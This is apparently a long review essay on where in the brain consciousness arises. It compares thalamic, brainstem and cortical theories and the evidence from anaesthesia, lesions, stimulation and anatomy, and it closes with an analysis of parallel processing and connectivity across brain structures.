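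The experiment shows that a thalamic nucleus can change how a cortical neuron combines its inputs, which is more than a relay does. It is less certain that this explains the loss of consciousness. The mice were awake while the nucleus was silenced, so disconnection within the cells that depend on it evidently does not abolish consciousness altogether. A defender of the theory would say that such a mouse loses some of its experience of touch and keeps the rest.

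Anaesthetics may also disconnect layer 5 cells without acting through the thalamus. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* traces one drug's effect to a potassium channel in the cortical cells themselves. However, *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes rodent experiments in which propofol, isoflurane and etomidate acted directly on thalamic cells. Anaesthesia and thalamic silencing have the same effect on layer 5 cells, but because the drugs act in both places, this does not show that anaesthesia works by silencing the thalamus.

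Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022) found a different change in the same cells. In *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, they report that anaesthesia synchronises the spontaneous activity of these neurons in mice, but not that of any other cortical cell type. Neurons that all fire together can carry little information, so this might abolish consciousness even if each cell could still combine its inputs. The two changes could also occur together. The experiments all support the importance of layer 5 cells, which is a weaker conclusion than the importance of the thalamus.

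Bachmann and colleagues reject the idea that the thalamus is merely an enabling condition, but they do not know whether it opens the connection across the whole cortex at once or can open it for particular contents. Much of their case depends on the answer. If the thalamus only opened the connection everywhere on waking, it would be an enabling condition, like a television's power supply. Steady stimulation of the right receptors might then replace it, in which case a brain simulation could leave the thalamus out.

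Aru and colleagues offer a better reason to think that no such substitute would work. In an experiment they cite, activity in the main touch area of the cortex spread to a second touch area through the thalamus, and silencing the thalamic nucleus involved stopped the spread. Steady stimulation could hold a gate open, but it could not carry a changing signal from one area to another. Direct connections within the cortex might carry some of the same signals, so the argument depends on how much signalling between areas passes through the thalamus, and on whether experience needs that signalling.

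### Different jobs for matrix and core cells

Whyte, Redinbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Thalamic contributions to the state and contents of consciousness*, accept most of this account but think it understates the role of core cells. Matrix cells project so diffusely that they can hardly specify what a person is conscious of, but they could determine whether the person is conscious and how strong a signal must be before the person notices it. Core cells have the more precise connections that would be needed to maintain a particular content.

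Whyte and colleagues base their account of the state of consciousness on how thalamic cells fire. In wakefulness the cells fire steadily, which keeps cortical areas responsive to one another. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia they fire in bursts that help drive the cortex back and forth between active and silent phases. A signal that arrives in a silent phase tends to die out, and because different areas enter these phases at different times, they stop communicating.

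Whyte and colleagues use the same matrix-cell circuit to explain the threshold for noticing a stimulus. In Takahashi's follow-up experiment, whisker touches had to be stronger for mice to notice them when the posteromedial nucleus was inactive. This supports a role for the thalamus in perception, but not for matrix cells specifically, because the nucleus also contains many core cells. Silencing the superior colliculus in the midbrain or the striatum in the basal ganglia had a similar effect.

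The case for core cells rests on another loop. Core cells excite neurons in layer 4 of the cortex, whose signals reach layer 6, and layer 6 neurons excite the core cells again. This circuit could keep a pattern of activity going after the stimulus has gone. Whyte and colleagues draw their best evidence from eye movements. The eyes jump about three or four times a second, yet the world does not appear to jump with them. Part of the mediodorsal nucleus, which is rich in core cells, sends the frontal cortex a copy of each command to move the eyes. When experimenters inactivated it, neurons in the frontal cortex stopped adjusting in advance to where the eyes were about to land, and perception related to the movement was impaired, although the movement itself was not. This suggests that the thalamus contributes to what an animal perceives, but it is not quite evidence that core cells hold conscious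 contents, which Whyte and colleagues call a conjecture.

They also suggest how the layout of the thalamus could explain three general features of experience:

- **Unity.** The cortex has far more neurons than the thalamus, so cortical signals that pass through the thalamus must be compressed. The thalamus then sends the simplified version back to many areas at once, which could help to make an experience a single whole.
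- **Distinctness.** Thalamic cells that project to the cortex hardly ever excite one another, but each one that fires also excites the reticular nucleus, which then inhibits a larger group of thalamic cells. Strongly driven cells withstand the inhibition and weakly driven ones fall silent, so one content tends to exclude its competitors.
- **Continuity.** Once a group of neurons in thalamus and cortex is active and its competitors are not, it has the most influence over which group becomes active next. Experience could therefore flow from one content to another without a break.

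These proposals describe what the anatomy could do, and nobody has shown that it does so when people are conscious. The explanation of unity is also incomplete. If cells in different thalamic nuclei hardly excite one another, compression should produce many separate summaries instead of one, unless the cortex joins them up. This is a problem for the view that the thalamus unifies experience on its own, but not for a theory of loops, in which the thalamus and cortex produce unity together.

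Whyte and colleagues conclude that the thalamus cannot be "a mere background condition" and that the cortex alone may not be enough to explain the contents of consciousness. They admit that a compressed signal could not contain the rich detail of visual experience and might supply only the gist of a scene. Their theory can leave the detail in the cortex, which Ward's theory cannot do.

### Ward's case for the thalamus as the site of experience

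Ward (2011), in *The thalamic dynamic core theory of conscious experience*, proposes that experience arises from synchronised activity in the dendrites of thalamic neurons. The reticular nucleus does much to coordinate this activity. The "core" in the theory's name is a changing group of synchronised cells, not the core type of cell. Ward and Guevara (2022), in *Qualia and Phenomenal Consciousness Arise From the Information Structure*, restate the four arguments for the theory.

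Ward's most important argument is that people experience the results of cortical computation, not the computation itself. For someone to see a cup, their visual system has to analyse the signals from the eyes into separate maps of colour, shape and movement and then combine them, but the person is aware only of the cup. Similarly, someone remembering a name is aware of the name but not of the search for it. A heading in Ward's lecture slides, *The Role of the Thalamus in Human Consciousness*, reads "We experience results, not processes". Ward reasons that if the computing happens in the cortex and nobody experiences it, the experience must happen where the cortex delivers its results.

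Ward argues that all common general anaesthetics affect the thalamus, and that the thalamus is usually damaged in patients in a vegetative state. In the best-known case, Karen Ann Quinlan had severe thalamic damage but a largely intact cortex. Ward and Guevara add that patients who had lost 30% or more of the neurons in the mediodorsal nucleus were always in a vegetative state. These findings suggest that the thalamus is necessary for consciousness, but *Regulation of cortical activity and arousal by the matrix cells* describes an old experiment that complicates this conclusion. Cats whose thalamus had been largely removed still behaved as if awake while their cortex produced slow waves like those of sleep, though nobody can say whether they experienced anything.

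The anatomical argument is that the thalamus is well placed to collect the cortex's results. The mediodorsal nucleus receives input from nearly all of the cortex, and its neurons have extensive dendrites with many kinds of synapse. Ward and Guevara estimate that about 90% of the traffic in the loops between cortex and thalamus runs from the cortex to the thalamus, which would fit the cortex sending its results there. But much of this traffic may adjust activity in the thalamus instead of delivering results to it. Some of it comes from layer 6 neurons, and Bachmann and colleagues note that only layer 5 neurons are thought to drive thalamic activity.

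Finally, Ward argues from synchrony in the cortex, which accompanies consciousness and which the thalamus helps to control. This is consistent with the thalamus being the site of consciousness, but it fits a theory of loops at least as well, since the experience could lie in the cortical activity that the thalamus synchronises.

### Merker's best estimate

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker proposes a thalamic site for a different reason. The signals that reach the brain are ambiguous. The same image on the retina could come from a small object nearby or a large one further off. Many theorists think the cortex handles this by assigning probabilities to the possible causes. But people see one object at one distance, not a set of probabilities. Merker (2012), in *From probabilities to percepts*, infers that the brain must somewhere convert the probabilities into a single "global best estimate"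 of its situation, and that experience is the content of this estimate. Merker's preferred location for this is the pulvinar.

A body can do only a few things at once, so whatever controls it needs one up-to-date estimate that combines sensory information, what the animal wants and what its body is doing. Merker (2013), in *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self*, points out that the cortex's 20 billion neurons (Merker's figure) can affect behaviour only through about a hundred thousand motor neurons.

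According to Ward and Guevara, Merker thinks the estimate would need only a few million neurons, perhaps as few as one million. They note that the pulvinar and the mediodorsal nucleus have several million each, so either could hold it. If Merker is right, the part of the human brain that produces experience could have one neuron for about every 16,000 in the cortex. The massive parallelism of the cortex would then help prepare for experience rather than produce it, contrary to the argument that this parallelism produces consciousness.

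The coherent estimate that an animal seems to need in order to act need not have a single location. Competition among workspace neurons and voting among Hawkins's cortical columns would each produce a single outcome without sending it to a separate store. The pulvinar may instead control how strongly cortical areas influence one another, as it does in the model by Jaramillo, Mejias and Wang (2019) in *Engagement of Pulvino-cortical Feedforward and Feedback Pathways in Cognitive Computations*. Injuries have not settled the matter, partly because complete destruction of the pulvinar on both sides is rare (*making sense of consciousness part 3 the pulvinar nucleus*, LessWrong).

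### Experience as an electromagnetic field

By 2022 Ward had a more specific answer to what experience is. Ward and Guevara identify it with an electromagnetic field that synchronised neurons in the thalamus generate, probably in the mediodorsal nucleus. All active neurons produce electromagnetic fields, because they move electric charge. Ward and Guevara give two reasons for identifying experience with the field rather than the neurons.

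The electromagnetic field is integrated in a way that the neurons may not be. Neurons influence one another mostly through synapses, which takes time and requires the right wiring, whereas their fields add almost instantly, whether or not the neurons are connected. If one group of neurons would produce a field E₁ at some point and another group a field E₂, the field there when both are active is E₁ + E₂. This would help with the problem that thalamic cells barely excite one another. The fields weaken quickly with distance, though, so only large, highly synchronised groups of neurons would contribute much.

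Their other reason concerns qualia, or how experiences feel. The neurons that process sight and sound are much alike and fire in the same way, so Ward and Guevara doubt that firing alone could explain why seeing differs from hearing. They propose that the thalamic field recreates, in coarse form, the structure of the information that reaches the senses, and that light and sound feel different because their structures differ.

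The theory does not easily explain why the thalamic field should be the conscious one. Synchronised activity in the cortex generates fields too, and fields from different parts of the brain mix. Most theorists who identify consciousness with a field have therefore chosen the field of the whole brain. Epileptic seizures produce very strong fields, yet people often lose consciousness in them, so strength cannot be what distinguishes the thalamic field. Ward and Guevara suggest that the field must also be complex, but they concede that it is hard to identify what makes the thalamic field special and that they have no quantitative argument for how it stays separate from the brain's other fields.

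Their main reason for excluding the cortical field is that people do not experience the processing that generates it. The field theory therefore relies on Ward's argument about results to locate consciousness, and does not independently support that argument. Ward and Guevara stress that the charges and currents fully determine the field, so any information in the field was already in the neural activity. Their case has to rest on how the field combines that information. If they were right, it would matter a good deal for brain simulation, because a computer that calculated the field would not generate it.

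### Can the thalamus be the site?

If the thalamus is like a valve, the loss of consciousness after thalamic damage shows that something has to pass through it or depend on it, but not that experience happens there. Ward and Guevara reply that damage to the intralaminar nuclei disturbs experience in general, whereas damage to a patch of cortex usually removes only the contents which that patch computes. But a valve would also produce this difference, since closing the main valve in a house stops all the water, while a blocked pipe affects one room.

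A better argument for defenders of the thalamus is that it is not much like a valve, which only changes how much water gets through. According to dendritic integration theory, thalamic input changes how cortical neurons combine sensation with context. According to Whyte and colleagues, the thalamus also compresses signals and helps one content exclude others. If even part of this is right, the comparison understates what the thalamus does. But this argument only supports the view that the thalamus is part of the mechanism, not that it contains all of it, because the cortex must still produce what the thalamus selects and reshapes.

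Another doubt is whether the proposed store is large enough. A view of a busy street seems to contain far more than a small thalamic nucleus could hold, and Whyte and colleagues expect compressed signals to lose detail. But a million neurons can carry a great deal. The lateral geniculate nucleus has about that many, roughly what Merker's store would need, and nearly all the visual detail that reaches the cortex passes through it. People may also overestimate how much detail they experience, since they see sharply only near the centre of their gaze. Merker's store would have to hold sounds, bodily feelings and thoughts as well as sights, though, so a million neurons may still be too few. The more important question is whether the pulvinar or the mediodorsal nucleus actually carries the detail that people report, which cannot be settled by counting neurons.

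The most damaging objection is to the argument about results, on which the rest of Ward's case depends. Being unaware of a computation does not show where its result is experienced. The same area, or even the same neurons, could carry out a computation and then hold the result. Aru and colleagues agree with Ward that people experience only results, and they give similar examples, such as speakers putting words in the right order without knowing how. But they explain this without placing experience in the thalamus. In their theory, a result becomes conscious if the processing sufficiently engages the layer 5 neurons that link cortex and thalamus, and otherwise the processing stays unconscious. In workspace theory, a result becomes conscious when it is broadcast, which also requires no thalamic store.

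Ward and Guevara could answer that any theory must explain why only some neural activity is experienced, and that a separate site explains this clearly while many cortical theories do not explain it at all. This is a fair requirement, but locating experience in the thalamus does not satisfy it either. People are no more aware of currents in thalamic dendrites, or of the reticular nucleus suppressing its neighbours, than they are of the computations in the visual cortex. Ward still needs to distinguish the thalamic activity that is experienced from the rest, and the same distinction could apply just as well to the cortex.

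To support Ward's claim, researchers would need an experiment that separates the result in the thalamus from the result in the cortex. If they could produce the thalamic activity that normally accompanies seeing a face while preventing the cortex from responding, and the person still reported seeing a face afterwards, the case for a thalamic site would be strong. None of Ward's four arguments rests on evidence of this kind.

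## The view that the brainstem is enough for basic experience

Some neuroscientists think the upper brainstem can produce a basic form of experience without the cortex or the thalamus. They accept that the cortex supplies most of what people see, remember and think about, but they deny that the brainstem's only role is to keep the cortex awake.

### From Penfield to Merker

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and the neurophysiologist Herbert Jasper developed an early version of this view in Montreal. Penfield operated on people with epilepsy under local anaesthetic and talked to them while removing diseased cortex. Patients could lose particular abilities, but they stayed conscious even when he removed large areas. In an absence seizure, by contrast, a person loses consciousness within moments, and recordings show abnormal waves on both sides of the brain at once. In *Epilepsy and the Functional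 Anatomy of the Human Brain* (1954), Penfield and Jasper inferred that consciousness depends on a central system connected to both hemispheres, which they called "centrencephalic".

Their central system included parts of the thalamus, so their theory was not purely about the brainstem. Penfield's patients kept most of their cortex, which may be why they stayed conscious. Later research found that absence seizures depend on the cortex and thalamus acting on each other, which weakens the case for a separate central source.

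Merker revived the idea in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), starting from a problem that any moving animal faces. A thirsty animal near a river has to take account of where the water is, how badly it needs to drink and whether it can get there without passing a predator. The answer to each question affects the others, so Merker argues that the brain does best to combine them in a single frame. The midbrain, the top part of the brainstem, is well placed to do this:

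1. The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, combines sight, sound and touch into maps of what is around the animal.
2. The periaqueductal grey, just beneath it, works with the hypothalamus to signal what the body needs.
3. The basal ganglia send the midbrain signals about which action to take next.
4. The three kinds of signal compete and constrain one another until the animal settles on one target and one action.

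The frame must also allow for the animal's own movements, since turning the eyes shifts the image on the retina even when the world stays still. Merker proposes that the brain solves this by modelling a stable world around a body, from a viewpoint inside that body, and that being conscious means having such a model. An animal could have one without language or self-reflection. Merker later gave the pulvinar a central role in humans, so the midbrain theory is best read as an account of the simplest kind of consciousness.

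This is a plausible account of how an animal chooses what to do, but a robot could combine the same three kinds of information and perhaps feel nothing. Blindsight is a more specific problem. The patients usually have an intact superior colliculus, so they should see something in their blind field if the midbrain frame is enough for visual experience.

Defenders can reply that damage to the cortex also disturbs the midbrain. In 1966 James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, and the cats then ignored objects on the opposite side. When Sprague also removed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side, they began responding to those objects again. The remaining colliculus could evidently guide the animal, but the first injury had suppressed it. Something similar might happen in blindsight. Still, the cats' recovery shows only that they could respond to the objects,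 which blindsight patients can do too.

### Feeling as the basic form of consciousness

Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals, looked for the origin of consciousness in feeling rather than perception. Electrical stimulation of sites deep in an animal's brain could produce organised displays of rage, fear or eager exploration. Animals also worked to turn some kinds of stimulation on and others off, which Panksepp took as evidence that the stimulation felt good or bad to them. SelfAwarePatterns' *Joseph LeDoux’s theories on consciousness and emotions* (2019) contrasts Panksepp, who located felt emotion in the lowest survival circuits, with the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux. In LeDoux's account, those circuits set off bodily changes, such as a faster heartbeat, but conscious emotion requires further processing in the cortex.

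The neuropsychologist Mark Solms argues more generally that researchers made consciousness harder to explain by concentrating on vision. People can process a picture without seeing it, but a feeling that nobody feels seems to be a contradiction. As Scientific American explains his account, feelings also guide an animal that has to keep deciding which of its many needs to attend to. Breathing, for example, is usually automatic and goes unnoticed, but someone running out of air feels an urgent need that overrides hunger and tiredness. From the feeling, they can also tell whether what they are doing is helping, which is useful when no reflex fits the situation.

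Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, attribute two functions to the upper brainstem. The ascending reticular activating system, a network of more than two dozen cell groups, keeps the brain awake. The periaqueductal grey makes wakefulness feel pleasant or unpleasant. It receives pain signals from the spinal cord and input from the hypothalamus, the amygdala and the cortex. Stimulating one part of it typically makes an animal flee, while stimulating another makes it freeze. Sal-Sarria and colleagues regard the two systems together as the minimum that experience requires. They also cite evidence, which Panksepp had highlighted, that extensive damage to the periaqueductal grey abolishes nearly all behavioural signs of consciousness.

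Solms's argument depends on what "feeling" means. If a feeling is conscious by definition, Solms still has to show that the brainstem activity is a feeling. If a feeling is any signal that ranks needs, it might well be unconscious. The body adjusts blood pressure without the person feeling anything, and a simple program can rank competing demands. Solms answers that needs differ in kind, so the brain cannot reduce hunger and fear to amounts of one quantity and must give each its own quality. That is a good reason for the brain to keep the signals distinct, but signals can be distinct without being felt.

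### The argument from pain

In 2026 the neuroscientists Marshall Devor and Mark Baron published a theoretical paper in *The Neuroscientist* that locates what they call "raw sentience" in the brainstem. According to *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness* (Dolan, 2026), they distinguish access consciousness, which is awareness of particular things such as sights and memories, from phenomenal consciousness, which is an underlying sense of being a conscious observer that remains when someone closes their eyes and covers their ears. Their use of "phenomenal consciousness" is narrower than usual because it leaves out experiences such as seeing red. Devor and Baron could therefore be right about the bare sense of being someone even if the experience of red depended on the cortex.

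The main evidence offered for this view concerns pain. Starr explains in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness* (2026) that stimulating the sensory areas of the cortex can make people see lights or hear sounds that are not there, but rarely causes pain, even in areas that normally respond to painful events. Devor had already made this argument in *Pain, cortex, and consciousness* (2007), adding that widespread epileptic discharge in the cortex does not cause pain and that damage to the cortex does not eliminate it. Baron and Devor point out in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* (2022) that people with epilepsy seldom feel pain as the warning sign of a seizure, whereas other strange sensations are common.

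Devor and colleagues explain the difference by what each sense has to compute. Recognising a face takes a great deal of processing, but the message of pain is just to fight or flee. *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* (2025) notes that this message is available at the first synapse in the central nervous system. It proposes that consciousness began with pain, and that the cortex began much later to send the results of its more complex computations to the circuit that was already conscious. *Searching in the wrong place*, a 2022 commentary on integrated information theory, similarly describes the cortex as streaming processed information to a "consciousness generator", perhaps in the brainstem. On this account, the cortex's enormous processing capacity adds to what people are conscious of but does not make them conscious.

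The evidence from stimulation is not clear-cut. Mazzola and colleagues (2012), in *Stimulation of the human cortex and the experience of pain*, found that fewer than 2% of stimulations caused pain, but the painful ones clustered in and around the posterior insula, a region of cortex folded inside the brain. Pain may also require a pattern of activity across several areas that a current at one point cannot reproduce. The lack of pain in widespread seizures does not rule this out, because such seizures produce abnormal activity and often abolish consciousness.

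The inference itself also has a problem. Devor and Baron have to explain why stimulating the visual cortex makes people see lights if the experience happens in the brainstem. If they say that the cortex sends a signal down to the generator, then the failure to evoke pain may mean only that pain signals reach the generator by another route. The experiments would show where different signals enter the system, and the generator could be anywhere those signals meet, including the thalamus or another part of the cortex.

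### The anaesthesia site in rats

Devor's laboratory has more direct evidence that a small part of the brainstem controls consciousness. General anaesthetics reach the whole brain through the blood, and most anaesthetists assume that they abolish consciousness by suppressing the cortex. To test whether acting on one site might be enough to do this, Devor and Zalkind injected tiny amounts of the barbiturate pentobarbital at points throughout the rat brain, on both sides at once. They report in *Reversible analgesia, atonia, and loss of consciousness* (2001) that injections into one small zone in the upper brainstem produced a state like general anaesthesia. The rats went limp, could not right themselves and did not react to painful stimuli, and their brain waves slowed. Devor and Zalkind wrote that the rats had "presumably" lost consciousness. They named the zone the mesopontine tegmental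 anaesthesia locus, now usually called the MPTA.

Later experiments used smaller doses and tested other explanations. Nafziger (2009), in *Tiny Region of Brain Says 'Lights Out'*, reports that Devor's team needed about a thousandth of the amount that would normally knock out a rat. Baron and Devor (2023), in *From molecule to oblivion*, describe successful injections of 10 billionths of a litre on one side of the brain, which they calculate would expose at most about 1,900 neurons to the drug. Injections less than a millimetre off target had no such effect. The same small doses injected into a vein also failed to produce it, so the drug was not working by leaking into the bloodstream. The drug also took effect within a minute or two, too soon for it to have spread through the tissue to the cortex.

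Two other groups have reproduced the effect with barbiturates. One of them could not reproduce it with propofol, a common anaesthetic that works through the same type of receptor, although injecting it did reduce responses to pain. Baron and Devor say that they have no obvious explanation for this and that propofol has consistently worked in their own laboratory. Ibraheem, Vaso and colleagues (2025) report in *Loss-of-consciousness* that a survey of the whole brain found no other site with the same effect.

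Anaesthetics normally inhibit neurons. Baron and Devor think that the drug inhibits small cells that usually hold back a group of "effector" neurons. Once released, the effector neurons fire and shut down activity elsewhere. The evidence is against the simpler explanation that the drug switches off the cells that produce experience. When the team silenced the MPTA with a local anaesthetic or with the nerve poison tetrodotoxin, the rats stayed awake. Destroying its neurons did not put them in a coma either, but made them sleep less and left them much less sensitive to pentobarbital and propofol. The team also tested the effector neurons directly by giving them an engineered receptor so that a drug could control them. Exciting these neurons helped to bring on anaesthesia, while inhibiting them had no obvious effect.

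Theorists who think the cortex produces experience can therefore reply that the MPTA is a switch, and Baron and Devor agree. They say it is not the "center of consciousness" and compare it to a flip-flop, an electronic switch with two stable positions. Devor had expressed the same doubt when the discovery was new, telling Bunk in *Research Notes* that the site was "the 'end of a rope'" that might lead to the circuit responsible for awareness. In their model, the effector neurons act through the thalamus and other relays to suppress much of the cortex, so someone who places experience in the cortex could accept every step. The rat experiments show that a few neurons can turn consciousness off, or at least appear to. The case for placing experience in the brainstem has to rest on the evidence about pain and about animals and people without a cortex.

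It is also uncertain whether the rats lost consciousness at all. *Paradoxical anesthesia* (2021) reports that their brain waves alternated between the slow pattern of deep sleep and a pattern resembling wakefulness, as they do in natural sleep. During the wake-like periods, the rats stayed limp and did not respond to a hard pinch. People in REM sleep, who have similar brain waves and are also nearly paralysed, often have vivid dreams. The rats may have had some kind of experience too, even if they could not feel the pinch.

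### Where the two sides disagree

Stimulation deep in the human brain can bring on severe depression or fear. Solms and others take this as evidence that such feelings arise beneath the cortex. Their opponents answer that the stimulation also changes activity in the cortex, which could be where the person feels the emotion. This is hard to settle by studying people with a working cortex, because any strong signal from deep in the brain is likely to reach the cortex.

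Defenders of the brainstem appeal to children born with almost no cortex, who smile and play, and to animals that still react emotionally after their cortex is surgically removed. Those who think the cortex is necessary reply that these may be unconscious reactions. Solms objects that people attribute feelings to cats and dogs on the same kind of evidence. This is a strong objection to anyone who relies on behaviour alone. But Michel also relies on how closely a brain resembles a typical human one, and a child without a cortex lacks the part that matters most to that comparison. Each side therefore interprets the behaviour according to what it already believes about the cortex.

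Better methods of stimulation might help researchers separate the two views. The neurophysiologist Daniel Freeman, who favours the deeper structures, has written a paper with Michel recommending transcranial focused ultrasound, which can stimulate these structures without surgery. Researchers would need to evoke a feeling that a person could report while ruling out a contribution from the relevant part of the cortex. Michel's example of restoring pain to someone who had lost it through cortical damage comes close to meeting this requirement, though other parts of the cortex might still contribute.

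### What the view concedes and implies

Supporters of this view claim that the brainstem alone could produce basic experience, not ordinary human experience. Merker told Scientific American that "everything that makes our world rich is a gift of the cortex", and Solms expects the deeper structures alone to support only a rudimentary form of consciousness. On this view, a person with only a brainstem might feel distress or comfort but would not recall a face or follow a line of thought.

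If that rudimentary form exists, many more animals are probably conscious. Fish, amphibians and reptiles all have the relevant structures, which evolved more than 500 million years ago, long before the mammalian cortex. Some researchers extend the argument to insects and octopuses, which have structures that may do a similar job. Nearly 600 scientists have signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), which says there is "at least a realistic possibility" that all vertebrates and many invertebrates are conscious. Signatories need not accept the brainstem theory, and one of them, Anil Seth, still leans towards the view that consciousness depends on the cortex.

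## Whether parallel processing is special to cortex

The first claim in the argument for the cortex is that the cortex is massively parallel and the thalamus is not. This claim is about wiring, so it can be tested without choosing between the theories described so far about where experience arises. As stated, it is false, because the thalamus also processes many signals at the same time, as do the retina, the basal ganglia and the cerebellum. The cortex stands out from these structures because its excitatory cells connect so densely with one another.

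### Parallel circuits outside the cortex

Parallel processing in vision starts in the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave each human retina, from roughly 20 types of ganglion cell. Most types cover the whole retina, so the brain receives many versions of the same image at once. In the fovea, where vision is sharpest, a single light-sensitive cone feeds one channel that responds when light increases and another that responds when it decreases. *Connectome of a human foveal retina* maps these channels synapse by synapse. Each channel has its own bipolar cell, which links the cone to a ganglion cell, and its own ganglion cell, which sends the signal to the brain.

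The lateral geniculate nucleus keeps many of these channels apart. In humans, its cells lie in six main layers, each of which receives signals from only one eye. Two layers contain large cells that respond well to movement and faint contrast. The other four contain smaller cells that carry fine detail and differences between red and green. Thin bands of a third cell type lie between the layers. The nucleus is the best-known relay in the thalamus, and with more than a million cells working at the same time, it is also one of the clearest examples of parallel processing in the brain.

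The thalamus is parallel on a larger scale too. *Sleep spindles in primates* (Yazdanbakhsh, Barbas and Zikopoulos, 2023) describes the core and matrix cells as belonging to two parallel loops between thalamus and cortex. The loops overlap, especially in higher-order nuclei.

The basal ganglia have a similar arrangement. *Parallel organization of functionally segregated circuits linking basal ganglia and cortex* (Alexander, DeLong and Strick, 1986) described five loops. Each one collects signals from several cortical areas, runs through its own parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus, and returns to a particular region of the frontal lobe. One loop deals with body movements and another with eye movements. Two involve the prefrontal cortex, and the fifth involves the anterior cingulate cortex, which has a role in motivation. Later tracing studies found connections between the loops, so they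 are not completely separate.

The cerebellum repeats much the same small circuit across its surface. Its granule cells, the most numerous neurons in the brain, send thin axons side by side through the branches of larger neurons called Purkinje cells. Anatomists call these axons parallel fibres, and a single Purkinje cell can receive synapses from more than 100,000 of them. The Purkinje cells form long, narrow strips, each with its own source of input from the brainstem and its own target beneath the cerebellar surface. If we measure parallelism by how many units work at once, the cerebellum is more parallel than the cortex, because it has about four times as many neurons.

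### How the cells connect with one another

Most neurons in the cortex are excitatory, and most of their excitatory synapses come from other cortical neurons. This is true even where sensory signals arrive. In the cat, the lateral geniculate nucleus supplies less than a tenth of the excitatory synapses in layer 4 of the visual cortex, its main target.

Bennett (2020), in *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit*, describes how pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 send axons sideways to one another and to inhibitory cells that suppress their neighbours. These connections are well established. Bennett's theory is that they produce a competition in which cells that respond to the same pattern excite one another and suppress cells that respond to a different pattern, so an ambiguous input ends with one interpretation active.

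Relay cells in the thalamus have long axons, but these axons rarely contact other relay cells, as Overwiening, Tesler and colleagues (2024) note in *A multi-scale study of thalamic state-dependent responsiveness*. In the cat's lateral geniculate nucleus, relay cells supply only about 0.3% of the synapses on other relay cells. Relay cells can still influence one another indirectly, through the reticular nucleus or the cortex.

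In primates, thalamic cells can also affect one another through local inhibitory cells. These make up about a third of the neurons in the primate thalamus but are scarce in rodents, according to *Biophysical Modeling of Thalamocortical Circuit Dynamics* (Zikopoulos, Matuk and colleagues, 2026). Many experiments on thalamic circuits use mice, so they may underestimate how much cells in the human thalamus interact.

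| Structure | What works in parallel | How its main cells influence one another |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | Columns and areas | Direct excitation, both nearby and over long distances, combined with local inhibition |
| Thalamus | Sensory channels; core and matrix loops | Hardly any direct excitation; mostly inhibition and routes through the cortex |
| Cerebellum | Parallel fibres; repeated strips | Granule cells excite Purkinje cells but not one another; Purkinje cells inhibit their targets |
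| Basal ganglia | Loops for movement, eye movement, planning and motivation | Mostly inhibition; the loops close through the thalamus and cortex |

The contrast between the cerebellum and the cortex is a matter of degree. Inhibitory cells in the cerebellum have direct electrical connections with one another, which run along one plane of the tissue, according to *Increased understanding of complex neuronal circuits in the cerebellar cortex*. The cortex also keeps some signals apart. In the area of mouse cortex that deals with the whiskers, clusters of cells called barrels alternate with zones called septa. Argunşah and colleagues (2026) found in *Local inhibitory dynamics underpin temporal integration and functional segregation* that barrels and septa process touch separately only if local inhibition develops normally between them. The cortex also needs inhibition to prevent seizures, which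 would soon occur if its cells only excited one another.

### An example with 1,000 units

A network of 1,000 units that all update at the same moment can show how much parallelism and integration can differ. Each unit calculates its next value from its current value and its inputs, and any change in either alters the result. We then disturb one unit and count how many of the 1,000 have different values from those they would otherwise have had.

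If the units are separate channels, a disturbance to one unit never changes any other. Suppose instead that each unit also sends its value to ten others, picked at random. After one step the disturbance has changed 11 units, the original and its ten targets. Each target passes the change to ten more, so allowing for overlaps, about 106 units have changed after two steps and about 655 after three.

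| Network | Changed after one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each unit linked to its ten nearest neighbours in a ring | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| Each unit linked to ten others at random | 11 | about 106 | about 655 |
| Separate channels plus one extra unit that receives from all and sends to all | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All four networks update 1,000 units at every step, so they are equally parallel. Only the links between units affect how far the disturbance spreads, and a few long-range links affect it much more than the same number of short ones. The cortex has far more of both kinds. Bennett's round figures of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses imply about 5,000 synapses per neuron.

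The last network is a reason not to dismiss the thalamus. Its channels have no direct links, but a single shared unit connects them all within two steps. The reticular nucleus works a little like that unit, although it has many cells and most of them act on only part of the thalamus. But counting steps overstates how well the shared unit connects the channels, because it sends them all the same signal, which cannot indicate which channel changed. Direct links can carry much more specific information.

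The example also counts every change equally, however small. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) estimated from measurements in living tissue that one extra spike in a neuron of a rat's touch cortex causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it contacts directly. Disturbances in the cortex therefore do spread, at least to the next neurons.

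### How much the cortex sends to the thalamus

Relay cells hardly contact one another, but they receive a lot of input from the cortex. A common estimate is that ten axons run from the cortex to the thalamus for every one that runs the other way. Overwiening and colleagues and *Compensating for thalamocortical synaptic loss in Alzheimer's disease* both repeat this estimate, but they rely on earlier publications and neither gives a species. The direction of the imbalance is more certain than its size. Rouiller (2000), reviewing work on rodents, cats and monkeys, also describes the projection from the cortex as the denser of the two.

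The ratio probably varies between species. According to *A Closer Look at Corticothalamic “Loops”*, the cells that project to the lateral geniculate nucleus make up about half of layer 6 in carnivores but only about 15% in primates. A ratio measured in cats might therefore be too high for humans.

Overwiening and colleagues also report that the cortex supplies about 50% of the synapses in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which again looks high for cats. Van Horn, Erişir and Sherman (2000), in *Relative distribution of synapses in the A-laminae of the lateral geniculate nucleus*, counted synapses with an electron microscope and corrected for large ones being more likely to appear in a thin slice. On relay cells, 7.1% of synapses came from the retina, 30.9% from inhibitory cells and 62% from the cortex and brainstem together. The same three researchers had estimated in 1997 that roughly half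 of the terminals from the cortex and brainstem belong to the brainstem. On that estimate, the cortex supplies about 30%, still four times the retina's share.

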